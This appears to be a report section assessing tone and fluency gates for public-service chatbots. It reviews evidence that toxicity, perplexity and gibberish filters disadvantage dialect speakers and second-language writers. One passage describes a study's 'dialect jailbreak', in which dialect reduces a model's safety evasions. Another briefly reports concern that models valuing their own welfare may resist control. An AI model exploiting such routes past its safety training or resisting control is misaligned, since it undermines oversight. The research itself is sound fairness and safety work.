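Some tone checks apply only to what the AI system writes. In Guardrails AI's *Politeness Check* (2024), the example that fails is a chatbot reply: "Are you insane? I'm not going to answer that!" Guardrails AI also lists its toxic language check for output. Holding an organisation's own chatbot to a standard of courtesy is reasonable and blocks no user.

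Other products do check what the user writes. According to Superwise's *Toxicity detection*, the company's input check stops the model from responding to a toxic message. By default, it scores each sentence and uses a threshold of 0.5. Arthur, another supplier, checks both prompts and replies, but it defines toxicity more narrowly as hateful or abusive speech about characteristics such as race, gender or religion. Under that definition, a claimant who swears about a lost form should pass.

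Toxicity filters differ across the large cloud platforms. Salesforce's *Toxicity Scoring with Models API* explains that its service scores the model's output by default and returns a flag, leaving the developer to decide what to do. The name of a cloud provider's "insults" or profanity filter doesn't show whether it applies to prompts, replies or both, or whether it blocks or only reports, so anyone who switches one on should check.

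### Protecting staff and discouraging abuse

Protecting the people who read users' messages is a serious reason for filtering. *Identity-related Speech Suppression in Generative AI Content Moderation* (2024) describes content moderation as generally low-paid and emotionally disturbing work, in which people spend their days looking at violent and sexual material. An office whose staff take over difficult chats or review transcripts has a duty to consider what those staff will see.

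However, staff don't read most chatbot conversations as they happen, so blocking a message before it reaches the model often protects nobody. When staff do read the messages, the office can hide an abusive passage behind a warning and still let the chatbot answer the question. A sentiment threshold is particularly bad at protecting staff, since it would hide a message about an accident but show them the insult. People whom the chatbot turns away may also phone the office, probably still angry.

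Suppliers also present these filters as a way to discourage abuse. Protect AI argues that catching toxic text in the prompt can stop a situation from escalating. This argument has some force on a forum, where an insult has a target and other people may join in, but less in a private conversation with a chatbot, where there may be no other person to insult.

Protect AI offers no evidence that blocked users become more civil. A stock refusal like the one in NVIDIA's tutorial probably wouldn't have that effect, because it doesn't mention tone. Such a refusal matters a good deal for a public service, because some of its angriest users are people it has already failed, such as a claimant whose form it has lost three times.

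Threats are different, and an office may need to act on them. But a gate that only discards a threat leaves the caseworker unaware of it.

### Whether polite prompts get better answers

An operator might also want a tone gate because polite prompts are supposed to produce better answers. The experiments below tested language models, not gates, and their results conflict.

The best-known result in favour of rudeness comes from Dobariya and Kumar (2025). *Mind Your Tone* tested ChatGPT-4o on 50 multiple-choice questions, each written in five tones. The model answered 84.8% correctly when the prompts were very rude and 80.8% when they were very polite, a gap equivalent to two questions. The gap almost disappeared when Dobariya and Kumar ran a 50-question test on the same model again in February 2026, with scores of 82.6% for very rude prompts and 82.2% for very polite ones.

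Other research offers weak evidence that rude prompts lead to worse answers. *Does Tone Change the Answer?* (2025) compared very rude prompts with neutral or very polite ones on GPT, Gemini and Llama models. The models did worse with very rude prompts in 27 of 36 comparisons, but few of the differences were statistically significant, and none of those were for Gemini. In one significant result, Llama scored 1.93 percentage points higher on professional law questions with neutral prompts than with very rude ones.

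Dobariya and Kumar then ran a larger test, with 570 questions from 57 subjects, and published the results in May 2026 in a longer paper, also called *Mind Your Tone*. In their July study of answer length, Kumar and Dobariya used questions from the same collection but told the models to reason step by step and reworded the rude and polite openings. The table gives the percentage of correct answers in each study.

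| Model | May, neutral | May, very rude | July, neutral | July, very rude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 81.3 | 81.2 | 87.8 | 88.2 |
| ChatGPT-5-nano | 82.4 | 78.0 | 86.4 | 87.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 89.4 | 90.0 | 90.1 | 87.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 70.9 | 67.0 | 88.3 | 86.0 |

Only Flash Lite did clearly worse with very rude prompts in both studies. ChatGPT-5-nano scored 4.4 points lower with rude prompts in May but 0.6 points higher in July, while Gemini 2.5 Flash changed in the opposite direction. If a change of instructions can reverse the effect, an operator can't assume that any particular tone will help. None of these models is among the most capable now available, so the figures may not apply to a new service.

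Flattery can reduce a model's accuracy more than rudeness does. In the May study, Flash Lite answered 60.5% of questions correctly when the prompt began with extravagant praise, compared with 67.0% when the prompt was very rude. If an operator blocks rude users to protect accuracy, the same reasoning applies to users who flatter the model.

Tone also changed the length of the answers, which affects cost because suppliers usually charge by the token. In the July study, Flash Lite used an average of 1,222 tokens after a neutral opening and 2,195 after a polite one, an increase of about 80%. ChatGPT-4o gave its shortest answers after the rude opening, averaging 223 tokens compared with 270 after the neutral one. But the rude opening included an instruction not to "give any extra text", which may explain the shorter answers better than the rudeness does.

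Mehta, Saxena and Chhikara (2026) concluded in *No Universal Courtesy* that the effect of politeness also depends on the language and the model. They analysed 22,500 pairs of prompts and responses in three languages, with five levels of politeness, and rated the responses on eight qualities, including clarity, depth and readability.

Even a consistent benefit from politeness would not justify blocking anyone. ChatGPT-5-nano had the largest loss from very rude prompts in the table, and it still answered 78.0% of them correctly. A blocked user gets no answer. If tone did reduce accuracy in a particular service, the operator could tell users and let them decide whether to rephrase.

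### Concern for the AI system

Some people object to abusive messages for the sake of the AI system that receives them. Business Standard's *Can AI "feel" pain?* (2026) reports that from 12 November 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, bans "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" towards its models. The ban covers only extreme cases and exempts ordinary frustration, dark themes in fiction, and research. Anthropic has said it is highly uncertain whether its models have moral status, meaning whether their interests matter for their own sake.

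Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI work, argues that AI systems are not conscious and do not suffer. In TechSpot's *Anthropic wants to protect its AI's feelings* (2026), he calls protecting the welfare of models "very dangerous". He expects models trained to believe their welfare matters to become very hard to control.

Neither position gives much support to a tone gate. If Suleyman is right, there is no one in the chatbot to protect. Anthropic's rule, even if its caution is justified, allows the frustrated messages that a gate would stop. Scoring one message at a time also can't show whether cruelty is sustained, and a sentiment score doesn't measure whether it is needless. Enforcing a rule like Anthropic's would require a person or system to review a user's conduct over a whole conversation or longer.

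### Why politeness depends on who is writing

All these reasons for a tone gate depend on a filter being able to recognise rudeness, but communities disagree about what is rude. *Fighting Hate Speech, Silencing Drag Queens?* (Dias Oliva, Antonialli and Gomes, 2021) used Perspective, a toxicity tool developed by Jigsaw, to score tweets by prominent drag queens in the United States. A significant number of the drag queens' accounts received higher toxicity scores than those of white nationalists.

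The researchers attribute this partly to mock impoliteness, in which people insult each other without hostility. LGBTQ people use it to cope with a hostile world, and Perspective often failed to account for the different meaning a word had in that setting. *The use of 'reading' as an interactional practice of mock impoliteness* describes a form that drag queens call "reading". Outsiders might take the remarks as real insults, but drag queens value them as a way to build a thick skin. White nationalists may get lower scores because they can express contempt for a whole race in calm, formal sentences.

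The evidence comes from tweets, and people may write differently to a benefits office, but it shows that a toxicity score can rank speakers in nearly the reverse order of the harm they intend. Swearing does not always explain such errors. Sabadin and colleagues describe an earlier test in which four hate-speech classifiers handled harmless profanity almost perfectly but correctly classified only 18% to 40% of sentences in which people used a reclaimed slur, an insult that its targets have adopted for themselves. The training data presumably included plenty of harmless swearing and far fewer reclaimed slurs.

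The same threshold can also affect languages differently. The toxicity classifier that Sabadin and colleagues tested gave a typical non-hateful sentence a score of 0.03 in French and 0.83 in Portuguese, so a threshold of 0.5 would pass the French sentence and block the Portuguese one. The classifier's listed training languages did not include Portuguese, so this gap probably reflects poor calibration more than any difference in manners.

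Manners differ, though. English speakers often soften a request by phrasing it indirectly, as in "I was wondering whether you could send me the form." Someone from a place where direct requests are normal may write "Send me the form" and mean no disrespect. A second-language writer may know the polite convention but not yet know the grammar it requires. Some autistic people also prefer to write directly. Toxicity classifiers tend to score African American English (AAE) as more offensive than other English.

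## Checking the effect on speakers of dialects

Researchers have measured this tendency in toxicity classifiers and content filters since 2019. Nobody appears to have published a comparable test of a fluency or gibberish gate, so anyone judging one has to reason from these related tools.

### The 2019 findings

In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2019), Sap, Card and colleagues trained classifiers on two large collections of tweets that paid annotators had labelled for offensive or abusive content. They then used a program that estimates a tweet's dialect from its words to compare tweets in African American English (AAE) with tweets in English more typical of white Americans.

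The classifier trained on one collection wrongly labelled 46.3% of the inoffensive AAE tweets as offensive, compared with 9.0% of the inoffensive white-aligned tweets. The classifier trained on the other collection wrongly labelled 26.0% of AAE tweets and 4.5% of white-aligned tweets as abusive.

Overall accuracy did not reveal the problem. The classifier with the 46.3% error rate matched the annotators' labels for 94.3% of AAE tweets and only 87.5% of white-aligned ones. This is probably because annotators had labelled most of the AAE tweets in that collection offensive, so a classifier that leaned towards "offensive" usually agreed with them.

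When Sap and colleagues ran the classifiers on millions of other tweets, both were more than twice as likely to flag AAE. In a separate set of tweets by people who had stated their race, one classifier labeled Black users' tweets offensive 1.5 times as often as white users' tweets. Nobody had checked these tweets for offensive content, so the comparison assumes that neither group's tweets were more offensive on average.

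Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, trained a classifier on each of five datasets and found a bias against African American English (AAE) in all five. The classifiers used 11 negative labels in total, such as "hate speech" or "harassment", and gave nine of them significantly more often to AAE tweets than to white-aligned tweets. The largest gap was for "offensive", which one classifier gave to 17.3% of AAE tweets and 6.5% of white-aligned tweets. The only label that went the other way was "racism" in one dataset, and the classifier hardly ever used that label.

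Particular words could explain some of the gap, so Davidson and colleagues repeated the comparison using only tweets that contained the same slur or the same sexist insult. Most of the gaps shrank and a few reversed, but many remained. Among tweets with the sexist insult, one classifier labelled 7.4% of the AAE tweets as hate speech and 2.7% of the others. The researchers had no independent labels for these tweets, so they couldn't rule out real differences in content.

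### How a dialect becomes a warning sign

The bias can enter a classifier in five steps:

1. Researchers collect tweets by searching for words on lists of hateful terms. Davidson and colleagues note that one such search brought in a disproportionate amount of AAE, because its speakers often used some of the listed words.
2. Annotators read each tweet without knowing who wrote it or to whom, and decide whether it is offensive. Someone who doesn't speak AAE may take a friendly remark for an insult.
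3. The annotators' decision becomes the "correct" answer for training. In one of the collections that Sap and colleagues studied, the correlation between AAE and the label "offensive" was 0.42, where 0 would mean no relationship and 1 a perfect one.
4. The classifier learns any word or phrase that helps it predict the label, including ordinary features of AAE. Xia, Field and Tsvetkov (2020), in *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, point out that models tend to amplify the correlation in their training data.
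5. A harmless new message contains one of those features and gets a high score. If the classifier is part of a gate, the gate blocks the message.

Sap and colleagues give an example from Perspective, the toxicity tool that also gave misleading scores to the drag queens' posts. "I saw him yesterday" got a toxicity score of 6% and "I saw his ass yesterday" got 95%, though the two sentences can mean the same thing in African American English.

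Another experiment tested the annotators' part in this. Different groups of annotators rated the same 1,351 tweets, and some saw a note about each tweet's likely dialect. Annotators judged that AAE tweets could offend someone in 42.5% of ratings without the note, 33.1% with it, and 30.1% when they were asked to consider the author's likely race.

Since the tweets were the same, the information must have changed the annotators' judgement. But three quarters of the annotators were white, and some may have softened their ratings to avoid seeming prejudiced.

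Annotators' beliefs matter too. Sabadin and colleagues describe a 2022 study in which annotators who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate AAE as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic. They also argue that a shortage of data can't fully explain the bias, because AAE is a variety of English, the language for which classifiers have the most training data. Collecting more tweets would not help if annotators labelled them the same way.

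### An audit of image-prompt filters

Kim, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Not Safe for All*, tested newer filters with paired prompts, which have the same meaning but are written differently. These are content filters for requests to AI image generators, not language-quality gates.

The researchers started with 4,616 prompts in Standard English, 2,400 harmless and 2,216 harmful. They used the language model GPT-5.4 to rewrite each prompt in five other varieties of English: AAE, Chicano English (a variety influenced by Spanish), Singapore English, Indian English and Jamaican English. This produced 23,080 dialect prompts, each paired with its Standard English original, so a difference in subject matter could not explain a difference in blocking.

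Kim and colleagues ran all the prompts through three text filters. NSFW-T is an open-source classifier that blocks any prompt it scores above 0.5. LatentGuard compares a prompt with a list of harmful concepts and blocks it if the match is close enough. The third filter was OpenAI's moderation service. The table gives, as percentages, each filter's false positive rate on the harmless prompts and its detection rate on the harmful ones.

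| Variety | NSFW-T: harmless blocked | NSFW-T: harmful caught | LatentGuard: harmless blocked | LatentGuard: harmful caught | OpenAI: harmless blocked | OpenAI: harmful caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard English | 15.58 | 71.62 | 3.79 | 37.27 | 0.21 | 30.01 |
| AAE | 32.37 | 88.09 | 8.08 | 52.39 | 0.09 | 26.90 |
| Chicano English | 43.75 | 76.13 | 2.83 | 45.17 | 0.21 | 28.16 |
| Singapore English | 21.29 | 74.06 | 8.62 | 41.92 | 0.25 | 28.52 |
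| Indian English | 15.70 | 69.41 | 1.29 | 34.56 | 0.17 | 29.78 |
| Jamaican English | 8.04 | 73.24 | 6.46 | 41.69 | 0.17 | 25.41 |

NSFW-T wrongly blocked about twice as many harmless prompts in AAE as in Standard English, and nearly three times as many in Chicano English. AAE raised the scores of both harmful and harmless prompts, which had the same effect as a stricter threshold for AAE speakers. NSFW-T therefore also caught more of the harmful AAE prompts.

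The same filter treated Indian English almost exactly like Standard English and blocked only about half as many harmless prompts in Jamaican English. A supplier that tested only those two dialects could honestly report that its filter did not penalise either. An operator therefore needs results for the dialects its own users write in.

LatentGuard's results are harder to judge. Kim and colleagues say it over-flags harmful prompts in dialect, but an operator would normally want to catch more of them. Users are worse off when it flags harmless prompts, and the rate of these false positives more than doubled for AAE and Singapore English but fell for Chicano and Indian English.

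OpenAI's service hardly ever blocked a harmless prompt in any dialect. It missed more harmful prompts in dialect than in the standard language, especially in Jamaican English. It also missed more in Bavarian, where it caught 24.14% of harmful prompts, compared with 31.86% in standard German. The filter therefore gives dialect speakers less protection without restricting their access.

Kim and colleagues also tested PromptGuard, which tries to steer the image generator away from unsafe pictures instead of rejecting the prompt. By their measure, it distorted about 20% of harmless images requested in Standard English and between 40% and 50% of those requested in each dialect, including Indian English. The measure is rough because it counts any large departure from the requested scene as a distortion, even if only the style changed.

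### What the typo test rules out

A filter might score dialect badly simply because the spelling and wording are unfamiliar. To check this, Kim and colleagues added random typos to the Standard English prompts. They used a separate model to measure how much each dialect prompt differed from its Standard English version, then adjusted the number of typos until the misspelled version differed by the same amount. If a filter reacted only to unfamiliar text, the typos and the dialect should have had about the same effect.

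Typos did not explain why NSFW-T had a higher false positive rate on dialects. African American English (AAE) raised the rate by 16.79 percentage points, while typos matched to AAE changed it by only 0.03 points. Chicano English raised it by 28.17 points, while the matched typos lowered it by 0.12.

One harmless prompt for a picture of a little girl at a dining table with some pizza scored 0.07 in Standard English and between 0.02 and 0.07 in five versions with typos. The Chicano English version, which begins "lil girl sittin at the dinner table", scored 0.90.

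The test is less conclusive for the other filters. In the comparison with AAE, typos alone raised LatentGuard's false positive rate by 3.09 points, while AAE raised it by 4.29. With OpenAI's service, detection fell by 4.60 points in Jamaican English, and typos accounted for 2.79 of those points. Kim and colleagues call the effect of typos negligible, which is fair only for NSFW-T's results on harmless prompts.

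The test also can't separate dialect from informality. "Lil" and "sittin" are common in casual writing, whereas the original prompts were in the clipped style of photo captions. NSFW-T may have learned to associate casual English with sexual or violent material. That would still harm people who write casually, including many who don't speak Chicano English or AAE.

### Whether machine-made dialect is realistic

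No native speakers wrote or checked the dialect prompts in this audit. Kim and colleagues had a different language model translate the prompts back into Standard English, and an automatic judge rated 98.46% as having the same content as the originals. This is good evidence that the prompts kept their meaning, but it doesn't show that a real AAE speaker would write "soft light comin' through da window", a phrase from one of the prompts.

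Research on reward models suggests that this matters. A reward model scores a chatbot's replies during training so that the chatbot learns to write replies people prefer. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 reward models on 1,843 prompts, each with a better and a worse reply, and used fixed rules to convert the prompts and replies into African American English (AAE).

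The 17 reward models were on average 4 percentage points less accurate at picking the better reply in AAE than in Standard English. All of them did worse, and for 12 the drop was statistically significant. One model correctly scored a refusal higher when the prompt was a Standard English request for a partner's iPhone PIN. When the prompt was "What my partner iPhone PIN?", it scored the reply that gave the number higher.

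Mire and colleagues also tested whether the models scored Standard English higher than AAE with the same meaning. All 17 did with the converted text. With pairs of texts written by people, six scored Standard English higher, nine scored the AAE higher and two showed no significant difference. The human-written texts were not replies to prompts, which may have affected the scores. Still, the conversion may have contributed to the bias found with the converted text, since the human-written pairs gave mixed results.

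*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) cites two earlier studies that found the opposite problem, with artificial AAE understating the effect of the real dialect. The false positive rates in the image-prompt audit could therefore be too high or too low for real AAE speakers, and only a test with messages that speakers wrote themselves would show which.

### Writing in a dialect and stating an identity

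A language model might also treat people differently because of an identity they state. In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) compared this effect with that of dialect. They gave two small open models, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-3-VL-8B, 2,219 unfinished sentences on sensitive topics and asked for a short response to each. Some requests included a statement such as "I'm Black Male and a Sales Executive". Others included no identity, but their instruction was written in AAE or Singapore English.

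Qwen never refused. Gemma refused users who said they were Black 7.5 percentage points more often than users who said they were white. For requests in African American English (AAE), the gap was only 0.6 points. Nearly 98% of these refusals were evasions, such as asking for the full prompt, rather than outright rejections.

Haq and Saldías call this a "dialect jailbreak", meaning that dialect gets past the model's safety training. For AAE, however, nearly all of the drop in evasions seems to come from leaving out the user's statement of identity. Out of roughly 2,200 responses in each group, Gemma evaded 630 requests from users who said they were Black. When users stated no identity, it evaded 116 requests in AAE and 95 in Standard English, so AAE itself didn't reduce evasions. The jailbreak explanation fits Singapore English better, where Gemma evaded only 16 requests.

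The AAE was also limited to one invented instruction, beginning "Yo, I'ma need some help wif this", and the rest of each prompt was in Standard English. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about people who write whole messages in AAE.

Gemma answered about 95% of the requests that contained an AAE instruction, so a gate that blocked those requests for their wording would have stopped messages that even a small model could handle. The results also suggest that adding "I am Black" to Standard English test messages is a poor way to check a gate for dialect bias, because stating an identity and writing in a dialect can have very different effects.

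### What this means for perplexity filters

The best available evidence on perplexity comes from *LLMs Silently Correct African American English*, which used 17,479 real AAE tweets, each paired with a Standard English version written by a language model. The researchers split each tweet in two and measured how well six language models predicted the second part from the first. The table gives the average perplexity on a test set of 2,000 pairs.

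| Model | Standard English | AAE | AAE compared with Standard English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 26.7 | 123.9 | 4.6 times |
| Phi-3 | 20.6 | 85.8 | 4.2 times |
| Mistral | 23.3 | 82.8 | 3.6 times |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 28.1 | 142.8 | 5.1 times |
| Gemma-3 | 56.3 | 133.4 | 2.4 times |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 15.5 | 67.7 | 4.4 times |

AAE was much harder for all six models to predict. But the comparison probably exaggerates the effect of dialect, because it sets people's tweets against tidier versions written by a machine. Some of the gap must come from slang, nonstandard spelling and missing punctuation, which also occur in tweets by white Americans.

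Whether writing in a dialect gets a message blocked depends on the gate's limit and the message's length. Suppose a gate blocks messages with a perplexity above 1,000, and AAE quadruples a message's perplexity. A short question that would score 300 in Standard English scores 1,200 in AAE, so the gate blocks it. A longer question that would score 50 in Standard English scores only 200 in AAE and passes. If the real effect is close to this size, the AAE speakers most affected would be those who write short messages.

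This is an inference, because none of the six models is the GPT-2 model that many filters use. It also doesn't apply to NVIDIA's two rules. The length rule blocks predictable text, so AAE speakers should pass it slightly more often than other people. Dialect alone should rarely trigger the rule for openings and closings.

Some features of AAE may raise perplexity more than others. The models' preference for Standard English was strongest in tweets with certain sentence patterns, especially multiple negatives such as "ain't nobody". A claimant who writes "Ain't nobody called me back" might therefore get a worse score than one who writes "My check be late".

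### What this means for gibberish classifiers

There is even less evidence about gibberish classifiers. The closest comparison is with the filters AI developers use to remove poor text from training data. *Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 such filters, covering language, toxicity and quality, on web pages in AAE and in the English associated with white Americans. Thirteen gave AAE pages lower scores, which makes developers more likely to discard those pages.

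This evidence against quality filters is weaker than it sounds, because many of the "AAE" pages may not have been in AAE. Deas and colleagues used a program to identify the dialect, and counted a page as AAE if the program gave it at least an 80% probability of being so. When native speakers checked pages from another collection that had scored this high, they found features of AAE in fewer than a third. Many of the misidentified pages were lists of search terms and rappers' names, which a quality filter ought to reject.

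A simple word list produced a much larger gap. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) examined a list of banned words used to filter a well-known collection of web pages. The list removed 42% of the pages in AAE and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those in white-aligned English. The study identified dialects with a similar program, so the exact figures are uncertain. Even so, adding a list of banned words to a gate is likely to affect some groups far more than others.

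Gibberish classifiers may have the same problem. A classifier trained on edited Standard English may label an AAE sentence without a form of "be", such as "She at work", as mild gibberish. One of the classifiers that Davidson and colleagues trained had a separate spam label, which it gave to 2.8% of AAE tweets and 1.5% of white-aligned tweets. Neither the example nor these rates show how often LLM Guard's classifier would block an AAE speaker.

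Operators should also look at any language check that runs before the gate. Davidson and colleagues cite 2017 research in which widely used language detectors were more likely to misclassify AAE as a language other than English. A service that accepts only English could therefore turn away AAE speakers before the gate scores their grammar.

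## Checking the effect on second-language writers

A perplexity filter's effect on second-language writers is hard to predict because studies disagree about whether their writing scores high or low. The best-known result is that it scores low, which would help these writers get past most fluency gates. The evidence comes from perplexity scores for essays and from AI-text detectors, which estimate whether a person or a language model wrote a text. None of the studies below tested a language-quality gate.

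### Why AI-text detectors flagged learners' essays

*GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2023) tested seven detectors on 91 practice essays for the TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers, and on 88 essays by American eighth-graders. People had written all the essays, so every "AI-generated" verdict was a false positive. The average false positive rate was 61.22% for the TOEFL essays and 5.19% for the American ones. All seven detectors flagged the same 18 TOEFL essays, and at least one detector flagged 89 of the 91.

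Many detectors treat low perplexity as a sign of machine writing, because language models tend to choose probable words. The 18 TOEFL essays that every detector flagged as machine-written had significantly lower perplexity than the others. Liang and colleagues suspected that a limited vocabulary was the cause, so they had ChatGPT rewrite the TOEFL essays with word choices closer to a native speaker's. Perplexity rose, and the average false positive rate fell to 11.77%. When ChatGPT simplified the vocabulary of the American essays, the false positive rate for those essays rose to 56.65%.

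The rewriting is better evidence than the original comparison, because the two groups in that comparison also differed in age and in the questions they answered. ChatGPT may have corrected some grammar, but that would normally lower perplexity, so vocabulary probably had the larger effect in these essays. But the sample was small and all the TOEFL essays came from one Chinese educational forum, so 61.22% is not a good estimate for second-language writers in general.

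That figure also doesn't estimate the share of learners a fluency gate would block, because detectors flag text with low perplexity and most fluency gates block text with high perplexity. These TOEFL essays should therefore pass a gate more easily than the American ones.

NVIDIA's length rule is an exception because it blocks long, predictable text. Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický (2026), in *Different Time, Different Language*, scored the same essays with a newer language model, and their averages convert to a perplexity of about 12.2 for the TOEFL essays and 19.9 for the American ones. NVIDIA's rule divides a text's length by its perplexity and sets a limit of 89.79. A text with a length of 1,500 would score 123 at the TOEFL perplexity and 75 at the American one, so the rule would block only the learner's text. NVIDIA calculates perplexity with a different model, so the real numbers would differ,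 but this rule could well repeat the detectors' bias.

### Plain words and errors have opposite effects

A learner who knows fewer words relies on common ones, which lower perplexity because they are easy to predict. Spelling mistakes, missing words and unusual word combinations raise it. Whether a learner scores above or below a native speaker depends on which effect is larger.

Suppose a native speaker writes a 20-token message with a perplexity of 50. A learner says the same thing in plainer words, and the learner's message would have a perplexity of 25 if it had no errors. Each error gives one token a probability of 1 in 10,000.

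| Errors in the learner's message | Perplexity | Compared with the native speaker |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | Lower |
| 1 | 34 | Lower |
| 2 | 46 | Lower |
| 3 | 61 | Higher |
| 4 | 83 | Higher |

A detector that flags anything below 30 would classify the error-free message as machine-written, and a gate that blocks anything above 60 would stop the message with three errors. The same learner could therefore be flagged by one tool or blocked by the other, depending on how carefully they wrote that day.

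In real learner writing, the high score does not always fall on the error. Muñoz Sánchez, Dobnik and Volodina (2024), in *Harnessing GPT to Study Second Language Learner Essays*, looked closely at 30 essays by learners of Swedish. When one writer left out the first word of the Swedish phrase for "anyway", the high score fell on the next word, which was correct. In the tenant's "payment not arrive", the missing "did" might likewise put the high score on "not". Some misspelled words in the essays got fairly low scores.

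### Czech and Swedish learners

Al Ali and colleagues compared 450 essays by learners of Czech with 450 by native speakers at school. They also compared 29 essays by proficient learners with 29 by native speakers aged 16 to 18. The table shows each group's average log score converted to perplexity.

| Essays | Second-language writers | Native speakers |
|---|---|---|
| English, from Liang and colleagues | 12.2 | 19.9 |
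| Czech, main groups | 32.5 | 24.3 |
| Czech, proficient learners and older students | 19.5 | 17.3 |

In the main Czech groups, the learners' perplexity was about a third higher than the native speakers', the reverse of the English result. The difference between the two smaller groups was not statistically significant. Al Ali and colleagues think errors affected the Czech results more because the language's complex word endings give learners more chances to make mistakes. The main learner group included only people who had studied Czech for at least two years, to exclude texts with too many mistakes. Beginners' texts would probably have had even higher perplexity.

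In Swedish, perplexity fell steadily as learners improved. Muñoz Sánchez and colleagues scored essays that had been graded on the Common European Framework, a scale of language ability that starts at A1 for beginners. These are the averages for the five levels from A1 to C1, again converted from logs:

| Level | Essays | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | 59 | 191 |
| A2 | 143 | 89 |
| B1 | 86 | 62 |
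| B2 | 105 | 52 |
| C1 | 96 | 39 |

Half of the A1 essays scored above about 150. A gate with that limit would have blocked those beginners and, judging by the spread of scores, almost nobody at C1. A limit of 1,000, like the one Alon and Kamfonas found for English prompts, would have let most beginners through. The scores came from a model trained on Nordic languages, so neither limit would have quite the same effect with another model.

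The researchers then compared 502 essays with their corrected versions. Correction lowered the perplexity of every essay. On average, a beginner's original essay had about 2.9 times the perplexity of its corrected version, and an advanced learner's had about 1.6 times. Once corrected, essays from beginner, intermediate and advanced courses had nearly the same average perplexity score.

This is the clearest evidence that errors raise perplexity, because the two texts in each pair had the same writer and subject. But there were no essays by native speakers, so the results don't show how large the gap between learners and native speakers would be at a gate.

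### The English results conflict

The largest comparison for English supports Liang and colleagues. In *Learning to Write Rationally*, Tang and van Hell (2024) used GPT-2 to measure surprisal in 11,000 TOEFL essays by speakers of 11 languages and 400 essays by native English speakers. Surprisal is high when a word is hard to predict, and it rises and falls with perplexity. Learners had lower surprisal than native speakers, and the least proficient learners had the lowest. The native speakers' essays came from a separate collection, so differences in topic may account for part of the gap.

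*The Hidden Link Between Language Learners and Language Models* (Holmes, 2026) found the opposite pattern in the same TOEFL collection, with more proficient learners writing more predictably. Holmes measured predictability with BERT, which predicts a hidden word from the words on both sides of it, whereas GPT-2 uses only the words before it. The more proficient learners were more predictable because they used conventional combinations such as "I strongly believe", where a weaker writer might put "I powerful believe". Holmes suspects that complete beginners' writing may also be predictable, since they rely on a few memorised phrases.

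The choice of model can't explain every disagreement. *Demystifying large language models in second language development research* (Cong, 2024) also used GPT-2, and found that English paragraphs by Chinese speakers were more surprising than native speakers' paragraphs. The difference was large in a set of 37 paragraphs from each group, all from one collection of college writing. In a set of 99 from each group, the difference was in the same direction but not statistically significant. Another model, T5, scored the learners' paragraphs in the larger set as less surprising than the native speakers'.

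The results may differ because Cong's smaller set contained final drafts of college assignments, while Tang and van Hell used timed essays, and people write differently under those conditions. Neither study tested this explanation. Results for learners also transfer poorly between collections. In *Cross-Corpus CEFR Classification through Artificial Learners Perplexities*, Stearns, McCrae and Gaillat (2026) built a system that uses perplexity to grade learners' English. Without retraining, its typical error was about twice as large on one outside collection as on another.

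An operator therefore can't assume that a perplexity filter favours or penalises second-language writers. The effect may depend on their proficiency, the kind of text they write and the model that scores it.

### Why essays are a poor guide to chat messages

Messages to chatbots are usually much shorter than essays, and researchers often leave out the part of an essay that most resembles a short message. Al Ali and colleagues ignored the first 50 tokens of each text because scores are less stable without enough context. Their method would therefore have excluded the tenant's entire 14-word question.

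Muñoz Sánchez and colleagues found that the opening words of an essay usually had high perplexity, whatever the writer's level, and suggested that ignoring the first five or six tokens could be reasonable. A filter that averages perplexity over the whole message counts those tokens, and a short message has few others to bring the average down. Each error also affects the average more in a short message.

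A gate that blocks high-perplexity messages will probably block beginners who send short messages with several errors more often than other learners. Learners who write correct, simple English may pass as easily as native speakers, or more easily. Both predictions are inferences from essays, and only scores for real messages from second-language writers could confirm them.

These studies also don't show how gibberish classifiers score learners' writing. A classifier trained to label grammatical errors as mild gibberish may penalize those errors even when plain vocabulary keeps perplexity low. The learner's sentence about housing benefit could then pass a perplexity filter and fail a gibberish check.

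### Bias without perplexity

A classifier can disadvantage learners even if its verdicts have little to do with perplexity. Al Ali and colleagues ran Plagramme, a current commercial AI-text detector, on the essays that Liang and colleagues had used. It wrongly flagged 21 of the 91 TOEFL essays (23.1%) and none of the American ones. That is far better than the 2023 average of 61.22%, but the gap between the TOEFL and American essays remains large. The detector's scores had almost no correlation with perplexity, so something else about the TOEFL essays must have caused the errors.

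Plagramme did much better in Czech, where it wrongly flagged 2% of essays by the main group of learners and 1% of those by native speakers. Al Ali and colleagues also trained two detectors and found no systematic bias against learners in any of the three. However, they ran Plagramme on at most 100 essays from each group, too few to rule out a modest difference.

One of the researchers' own detectors at first seemed to favour native speakers, correctly classifying 71.6% of their essays and 52.4% of the learners'. The cause was an unusual space character that appeared only in the native speakers' files. When the researchers replaced it with an ordinary space, accuracy on those essays fell to 42.4%, below the figure for learners. A comparison of how a gate treats two groups may therefore measure formatting instead of writing unless the files are formatted the same way.

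### Messages that mix languages

A bilingual user may write "I already sent the Mietvertrag, why you need it again?" because they know the German word for a tenancy agreement but not the English one. People who speak excellent English also mix languages when they name a foreign document or benefit. Correcting the grammar in such messages would not remove the foreign word.

The switch may sharply raise a message's perplexity score, especially if the filter scores the message in chunks. Suppose a 40-token message would normally have a perplexity of 50, but five of its tokens belong to a foreign phrase and each has a probability of 1 in 10,000. The whole message would have a perplexity of about 97. If all five tokens fell in the same ten-token chunk, that chunk would have a perplexity of about 707. A filter with a limit of 500 would therefore block the message if it scored each chunk separately,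 but not if it scored the whole message at once.

A language detector that gives each message a single label may also classify a message that is half English and half Polish as Polish. An English-only service may then turn the message away, even though its chatbot could understand both halves.

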